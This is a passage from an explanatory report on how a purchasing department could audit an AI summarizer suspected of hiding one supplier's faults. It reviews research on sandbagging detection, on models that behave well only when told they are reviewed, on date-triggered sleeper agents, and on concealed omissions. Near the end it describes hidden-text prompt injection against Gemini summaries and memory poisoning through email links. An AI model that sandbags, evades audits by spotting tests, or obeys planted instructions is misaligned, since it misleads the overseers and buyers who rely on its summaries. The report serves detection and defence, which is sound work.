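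The probes had correctly given Cedar high deception scores across many tasks, but the auditors did not trust the scores enough to act on them. They had some reason for caution, because double negatives set off the probes on both Baobab and Oak. Later analysis also found that Oak's scores were no higher when it was sandbagging than when it was performing normally.

The most useful method was to train a model on one correct answer to a task, then see how much its performance on that task improved. Cedar improved sharply. Oak improved by about 35 percentage points on the hacking tasks, but only in later tests, because the auditors ran out of time to try the method on it during the game. However, Baobab, which was not sandbagging, also improved by 10 points on difficult science questions. Taylor and colleagues concluded that sandbagging may be easier to remove than to detect. The auditors did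 better in an earlier trial game with simpler models, where they caught one of two sandbagging models and raised no false alarms. The games involved only ten models and one team of auditors, too few to provide reliable detection rates.

Unlike all these tasks, summarizing has no clear right answer. A department could train a copy of its summarizer on one thorough summary of a Harrow audit, but this would probably make its summaries of every supplier more thorough. Evidence of steering would be a larger improvement for Harrow than for comparable firms, and measuring that difference would again take hundreds of facts.

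*Noise injection* needs no examples of good performance. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, added small random numbers to models' weights. This normally makes a model worse. But if the model is sandbagging, the noise may disrupt the sandbagging before it does much damage to the underlying ability, so performance improves. They measured this with an improvement ratio:

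*φ* = *m* / *b*

Here *b* is the score without noise and *m* is the best score with noise. The researchers tried 100 noise levels, with five random draws at each. For one Llama model on a general-knowledge test, the ratio averaged 1.06 when the model was trying and 1.45 when it had instructions to underperform. A simple classifier using these ratios averaged 96.2% accuracy on models it had not seen before. However, each model appeared in both an honest and a sandbagging version, and sandbagging will probably be much rarer in real audits.

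The method also worked on a model that had no instruction to fail. Mistral Large read a note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well at arithmetic, and it got 66.6% of 30 problems right. With certain amounts of noise, it got all of them right.

Taylor and colleagues got much weaker results from a version of noise injection they tried after their game. The average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where their models sandbagged and 1.038 on tasks where they did not, and the two groups overlapped. Models that were not hiding any ability often improved a little, partly because the best of many noisy scores tends to be high by luck.

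This would make the tilt in the running example hard to detect. If noise removed the steering completely, coverage would rise from 63% to 70%, a ratio of 1.11. But if noise had no effect and the department scored 500 sets of summaries on 600 independent facts each, the best set would still reach about 69% by luck, a ratio of 1.10. One honest model in Tice and colleagues' tests averaged 1.14. The department would do better to choose one noise level in advance and compare the change for Harrow with the change for other suppliers.

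Asking a model whether it sandbags is easy, but the answers can be wrong. *AuditBench*'s models rarely confessed to the behaviours they had, and some ordinary models make false confessions. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked several models 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed on 3 of them and Llama 3.1 8B on 6, while Gemma 3 27B and two of OpenAI's open-weight models made no false confessions.

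### Training a model on the suspected behaviour

A model that already has a hidden behaviour may learn to show it openly faster than a model without it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test based on this idea. The researchers train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but update only a small share of its parameters, usually 3% to 25%. They then divide the model's score for the behaviour by the score after training without that restriction. A high ratio suggests that the behaviour was already there.

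One of their test models is unusually relevant to summaries because it left out clear dangers in a user's plans, but only when its system prompt said that nobody would review its replies. Ten attempts to elicit the behaviour, with 100 replies for each, could not distinguish this model from an honest one. Limited training could, because the model with the hidden behaviour learned to omit dangers in general faster than the honest model did. The same was true of four other behaviours, including flattery of bad reasoning and leaving tasks unfinished.

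The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted, Qwen3.6-35B's occasional false claims to have run code. Training 5% of the model's parameters recovered 64% of the score that unrestricted training produced for this behaviour. It recovered none of the score for angry outbursts or for recommending hard drugs, neither of which a large search for odd behaviour had found in the model.

A department could train some copies of its summarizer on summaries that blatantly hide Harrow's faults, and others on summaries that hide a rival's. If the copies learned to hide Harrow's faults much faster than the rival's, the department would have a reason to investigate. This test might reveal a tilt even if nobody knew the trigger. But the hidden behaviours in Kane and colleagues' tests were strong once activated, and a 7-point tilt might speed up learning only slightly. The model could also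 learn to hide a firm's faults more easily because the firm has a good reputation. Kane and colleagues did not establish false-alarm or miss rates, and the method doesn't reveal what triggers the behaviour.

### Customer and developer access

A customer that rents its summarizer over the internet can use only some of these methods:

| Access to the model | Who usually has it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
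| Sending text and reading replies | Any customer | Direct questions, conversations led by an auditing agent, changes of name |
| Supplying the start of a reply, or having the model continue raw text or write user messages | Customers of some services, anyone running an open-weight model, the developer | The prompting tools that did best in *AuditBench* |
| Fine-tuning | Customers of some services, anyone running an open-weight model, the developer | Training on one correct answer |
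| Reading or changing the internals | Anyone running an open-weight model, the developer | Probes, sparse autoencoders, noise injection, limited training |
| Reading the training data | Usually only the developer | Searching for poisoned examples |

Providers could narrow this gap without handing over their weights. Noise injection, for example, requires changing the weights but not seeing them, so a provider could let customers request a noisy version of a model. Kane and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning services could offer limited training. Customers would still have to trust the provider to run the test on the model that writes their summaries.

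Even with full access to the weights, an auditor can miss steering that comes from the system prompt. If somebody has added "keep remarks about Harrow brief" to that prompt, a probe or data search will probably find nothing unless the auditor runs the model with it. Reading the system prompt would take a few minutes, so the department should do that before paying anyone to examine the model. It should also run at least some tests through the complete summarizer, with its usual instructions and software.

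### Models that recognize a test

A model could pass many of these tests by recognizing them and behaving well only then. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites earlier work which found that leading models, when asked, can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use well above chance. It is less clear whether this changes their behaviour. In some experiments, making a model more or less aware of being tested changed how safely it behaved, but the size and direction of the effect varied between models. In another, adding or removing explicit remarks about testing in the reasoning of open-weight models had at most small effects. A model can also recognize a test without mentioning it, so the absence of such remarks is weak evidence that it is unaware of being tested.

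Kane and colleagues' models behaved well whenever the system prompt mentioned review, so an auditor who added "all summaries are audited" would have switched off the bad behaviour and could easily have been fooled. Any customer who controls the system prompt can test for this by summarizing the same documents twice, once with a line saying that staff will check every summary and once with a line saying that summaries go straight to the reader. An uncompromised summarizer might also be more careful when the prompt mentions a check, but that should apply to every supplier, so a change that affected only Harrow would be suspicious.

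*Propensities Please* uses fine-tuning on synthetic documents to try to expose models that behave well only to avoid getting caught. In its sandbagging test, the model is told that it must do badly on a harmless data-analysis question to remain deployed. A model that doubts this has no reason to underperform, so the test checks whether a model that believes the threat will sandbag. A summarizer that learned to slant its summaries out of habit might not respond to threats at all, because it would need no plan to deceive.

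Old documents can also allow a summarizer to distinguish a test from real use. One sleeper agent behaved normally when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and misbehaved when the year was 2024. A summarizer that favours Harrow only in documents from this year would show no bias on last year's files. An auditor who uses archived documents should therefore update the dates in some copies and compare the summaries with those of the originals.

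The safest summaries to check are those that staff have already requested for their work. If the department chooses which ones to check only after the summarizer has written them, nothing in the documents can reveal the choice. Testing this way is slow, because the department has to pool results across different documents and can't get more evidence by running the same document a hundred times.

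## Investigating the summarizer as a possible insider

Companies already search the records of ordinary work for trusted staff who misuse their access, a practice called *insider-threat analytics*. An employee who steals designs may open only files that the job allows, so no single action shows the theft, just as no single summary reveals steering. A purchasing department can use some of these methods to investigate a summarizer, though fewer than one might hope.

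### How companies look for insiders

Google has used a system called Facade since 2018. Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Facade*, explain that it compares each employee's team, meetings and code reviews with the people who usually open a given file. In theory, its scores rank accesses by their *lift*:

lift = P(file | employee's context) / P(file)

Suppose chip plans account for 1 in 10,000 of all accesses, 1 in 100 among chip designers, and 1 in a million among advertising sales staff. The lift is 100 for a designer and 0.01 for a salesperson, so access by the salesperson is far more suspicious.

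Auditing single events would have meant thousands of audits a day. Google therefore groups each person's events by week, clusters the similar ones, and adds up the highest score from each cluster, so several different oddities count for more than one oddity repeated many times. In a test, 15 volunteers spent two weeks looking for secrets outside their normal work, and the system caught three or four of the volunteers with ten audits a day. Ten random audits a day among more than 100,000 staff would probably have caught none. But the test took 140 audits, so at most about 3% of them caught a volunteer.

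Most published research relies instead on the CERT dataset, 500 days of simulated office records with planted insiders. *The Cert Dataset Decade* (Jurišić and Tomičić, 2026) reviews 131 studies that used it and describes a "performance bubble" resulting from their preference for an easier version. Nearly half used version 4.2, which has 70 insiders among 1,000 users, and fewer than a quarter used the harder version 6.2, which has 5 among 4,000.

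On version 4.2, *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) shows why analysts score people instead of events. F1, which combines precision with the share of insiders caught, was 0.088 when the system had to identify the right days and 0.675 when it only had to identify the right people. The system caught 57 of the 70 insiders and wrongly flagged about 42 other people. Requiring several kinds of evidence before an alarm cut false positives from about 80 a day to 6. On version 6.2, *A Bayesian Correlated Equilibrium for Early Insider-Threat Detection* (2026) reports detecting up to 28.3% of insiders before any data left, with a false-positive rate below 1.6%. If that rate applies to people, the system could flag about 64 innocent people to catch one or two insiders.

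Detection is probably harder in real offices than in the CERT data. In *Bridging the Gap*, Glasser and Lindauer describe how the data was made and warn that it can confirm that a system detects a defined anomaly, but not that the anomaly indicates malice. Kantchelian and colleagues add that the innocent users in the data are too predictable, which can make false-alarm rates look too low. According to *OrgForge-IT* (2026), the data also lacks the chat threads and work tickets of a modern office.

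*Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (Ghantasala, Lakkaraju et al., 2026) tested a detector on real login records from Los Alamos that included attacks by an authorized team. The detector compared users with their peers and their own past. At about ten alerts a day, 95% of its alerts were false, and it caught 12% of the user-days with attacks. Simply counting new destinations ranked the attacks slightly better than the detector did. On simulated attacks added to the same records, the detector's AUROC was at least 0.97 for noisy attacks, such as password guessing, but only 0.64 for slow, quiet ones, which are much closer to steering.

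### Where a summarizer differs from an employee

In the running example, the summarizer omits 37% of adverse facts about the favoured supplier and 30% of those about other suppliers, a lift of only about 1.2. Insider-threat detection systems look for much more extreme events. In *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data*, Beadles and Cain (2026) could recover long CERT campaigns by combining a few highly unusual periods, but a slight bias spread across many summaries may not produce any such periods.

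Kantchelian and colleagues say their method, Facade, doesn't apply to AI agents or service accounts, because it describes people by whom they work with, and a summarizer has no coworkers. Facade also drops an alarm when several people in similar jobs did the same thing, since they probably had a shared business reason. But if one summarizer serves every buyer and leaves out a late delivery, all their summaries have the same gap, so the agreement isn't evidence of a business reason. The department has to compare the summarizer's output across suppliers or against a reference model's.

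The summarizer's own past behavior is an equally poor baseline if somebody compromised it before the records began. Kantchelian and colleagues tested Facade by adding copies of the attacks to its training data as normal activity. Facade could still find some of the attacks after four copies, but did worse than chance after 256.

Analysts investigating people can also look for motives, such as a denied promotion. A summarizer has no career or private life to examine, but analysts can look for motives among the people who can change it and the suppliers that might pay them. Ordinary insider analytics can help monitor the people with access, for instance by flagging when someone who never edits configuration files changes the system prompt a week before a contract renewal.

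The department has a great advantage in investigating a summarizer rather than an employee, because it can rerun the summarizer on its inputs from March with different instructions and see what it would have written.

### Asking who gains

To find out whether a tilt changed any decisions, the department can replay its orders. For each order, it needs the bids, the scores, the winner and the summaries the buyer read. It then replaces the summaries about one supplier with a reference model's summaries of the same documents, rescores the bids, and checks whether the winner changes.

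Some winners will change by chance, because two honest summarizers keep different facts, so what matters is whether the changes mostly favour one supplier. In the closely contested market described earlier, buyers deduct two points for each reported adverse fact, and the favoured supplier competes for 250 orders a year. If the two models disagree as often as in the earlier comparison, replaying a year's orders would change about 33 winners. The favoured supplier would have won 25 of those orders only with the original summaries, and 8 only in the replay. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven in its favour would occur about 0.2% of the time.

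Replaying orders takes longer than a pooled test of coverage to detect the 7-point tilt. But it works much better against a summarizer that hides one fact in each of the 25 closest contests, because hiding so few facts barely changes coverage. A year of replayed orders would show roughly 30 gains and 5 losses.

Almost any bias in the summaries benefits somebody, even if it is accidental, so an investigator who searches 500 suppliers and every purchasing manager for a beneficiary will probably find a plausible one. It is safer to choose a suspect using the first half of the records and test the suspicion on the second half. The investigator should also group the orders by manager, because the person who gains may be a manager taking commissions from several suppliers. Even a clear result doesn't show that the beneficiary knew about the steering.

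### Records to keep

An investigator can rerun only what the organization has saved. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) calls for activity logs, system documentation and information about tools, including system prompts and change logs. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends keeping as much as possible of the context, meaning all the text available to the model. For a summarizer, that means saving:

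- each source exactly as the model received it, including text that a reader wouldn't see
- the summary exactly as staff saw it
- the system prompt, any saved memory, and the order of the files
- the model version, temperature and other settings, and software version
- a log of who changed any of these, and when
- the order number and scores for the decision that followed

*Beyond Predictable Paths* mentions keeping logs for at least six months. In the running example, six months of logs would be enough to detect the 7-point tilt if the department already suspected the favoured supplier, but not to test all 500 suppliers or replay a year of orders. A year would be a more useful minimum.

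Records may not be enough if the provider of a rented model withdraws the version under investigation. The department can prepare by storing ten extra summaries of each of a few dozen documents while each version is in use. People who can edit the summarizer should not be able to edit or delete any of these records.

### A weekly sampling plan

An automated coverage check can process every summary, but it makes mistakes, so people need to read some of the originals. Two readers should each list the essential facts in a document before seeing its summary. How often the readers agree indicates how reliable their lists are. As with any check on live summaries, the department should choose the documents only after the summarizer has processed them.

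An auditor can avoid most of the argument about which facts matter by using *planted documents*. The auditor writes a realistic inspection report with five essential adverse facts, submits it through the normal system under two suppliers' names, and counts how many of those facts appear in each summary. The auditor must remove the planted reports before a buyer acts on them.

Here is a possible budget for the running example, assuming 20 minutes for each reading and 30 minutes to write each planted report:

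| Weekly task | Amount | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|
| Review results of the automated check | 1,000 summaries | 1 |
| Double reading, chosen at random | 10 documents | 6.7 |
| Double reading for the week's closest order | 5 documents | 3.3 |
| Planted documents | 6 reports, each under two names | 3 |
| Replaying orders | 5 orders | 1 |
| Following up alarms | As needed | 3 |
| **Total** | | **18** |

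That is about half of one person's working week. At the costs given earlier for a clinical system, the automated check would add $30 to $130.

The random readings can't detect the tilt by themselves. At most 5% of the documents concern the favoured supplier, so readers would see one about every two weeks at best. The main purpose of the readings is to measure how many omissions the automated check misses. If documents contain one adverse fact on average, a year of random readings would also estimate the company's overall coverage to within about four percentage points.

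The planted reports provide 30 adverse facts a week under each name. If the facts are independent, it would take little more than a week to detect a summarizer that kept only 30% of one supplier's faults, but about nine months to detect the 7-point tilt. The department can test only a few suppliers this way, so it should start with those that have the most money at stake. For smaller tilts, it would do better to swap names in archived documents, which requires almost no writing.

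### From a signal to a cause

If the automated check raises an alarm about the favoured supplier, the investigator should first save all the records, then read the system prompt and its change log. Reading these would have exposed the instruction about Musk and Trump in Grok's system prompt. If neither looks suspicious, the investigator should summarize the documents again under the original conditions. If the gap doesn't reappear, it may have been chance, or the provider may have changed something since.

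If the gap does reappear, the investigator can change one component at a time and see when coverage returns to that of comparable suppliers:

| Change | Suspect this if the gap disappears |
|---|---|
| Remove hidden text from the sources | Text planted in the documents |
| Clear the saved memory | An instruction planted in the memory |
| Restore the approved instructions | Altered instructions |
| Reverse the order of the files | An accidental effect of file order |
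| Return to the previous model version | The model update |
| Run an authentic copy of the approved model | The provider's software, or weights altered after approval |
| Replace the supplier's name with an invented one | A backdoor or the supplier's reputation |

If a suspected component causes the gap, adding it to a clean system should reproduce the gap. For example, if coverage is 63% with the current instructions and 70% with the approved ones, whichever model version the investigator uses, the instructions are the likely cause. If coverage is 63% only when the current model and current instructions run together, each may pass when tested separately, so the investigator also has to test combinations.

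Twelve weeks of records should be about enough for each comparison. However, testing seven changes gives seven chances of a misleading result, so the investigator should confirm the cause on documents that were not used to find it.

Planted text has already altered an AI summary, at least in a demonstration. SecurityWeek's *Google Gemini Tricked Into Showing Phishing Message Hidden in Email* describes how researcher Marco Figueroa hid an instruction in an email in white letters on a white background. When a user asked Google's Gemini to summarize the email, the summary included a fake warning about a compromised password, with a phone number to call. Google said it had seen no such attack in real use (TechBriefly, 2025). The same method could carry an instruction to leave out complaints, and a defect missing from a summary is far less conspicuous than a false security warning.

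Planted text can also affect later summaries if the assistant saves it to memory. Microsoft (2026) examined links in emails over 60 days and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies that tried to do this, many of them behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Some asked the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. These were legitimate businesses promoting themselves, so an ordinary supplier could try it too. Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure their effect on summaries, and some previously reported behaviours no longer worked. Microsoft recommends searching email and message logs for links to AI assistants that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source".

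Finding the component doesn't show whether anyone intended the steering. An update that lowers coverage equally for every supplier probably made the summarizer worse in general. One that affects a single supplier is more suspicious, though the cause may be the firm's reputation, which the name tests described earlier can help rule out. An altered instruction is easier to investigate because somebody wrote it. But that person might have added "keep summaries under 60 words" to save time and accidentally helped the supplier with the longest audits. To establish intent, the investigator needs evidence about people, such as messages, payments, or a false explanation of the edit.

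### Who should investigate, and what it costs in privacy

The purchasing department shouldn't run the investigation alone, because its manager could be benefiting from the steering. The team that configures the summarizer and the company that supplies it also have reasons to prefer an innocent explanation. An internal audit team that reports to someone outside purchasing would be a better choice, working with a technical specialist who had no part in building or choosing the summarizer. The auditors should keep the planted documents secret from anyone who can change the summarizer.

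Investigators will need access to a lot of private material. Saved sources may include complaints about named employees, medical absences or confidential prices, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* lists users' prompts among the sensitive records. Linking summaries to orders creates a detailed history of each buyer's decisions, which a manager could use to judge performance. Staff who expect this may stop putting candid remarks in writing, which would make the source documents less useful.

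Google excluded private meetings, personal accounts and general browsing from the data Facade could use, checked that the system did not flag certain groups of employees too often, and explained the method to staff. An audit of a summarizer can collect even less data about people, because most of its tests need only documents, summaries and order numbers. The company can replace buyers' names with codes, keep the key outside the audit team, and delete the records after a year unless an investigation is open. The auditors would need a name only if the tilt was linked to one person's orders or edits, and someone outside the team should have to approve releasing it.
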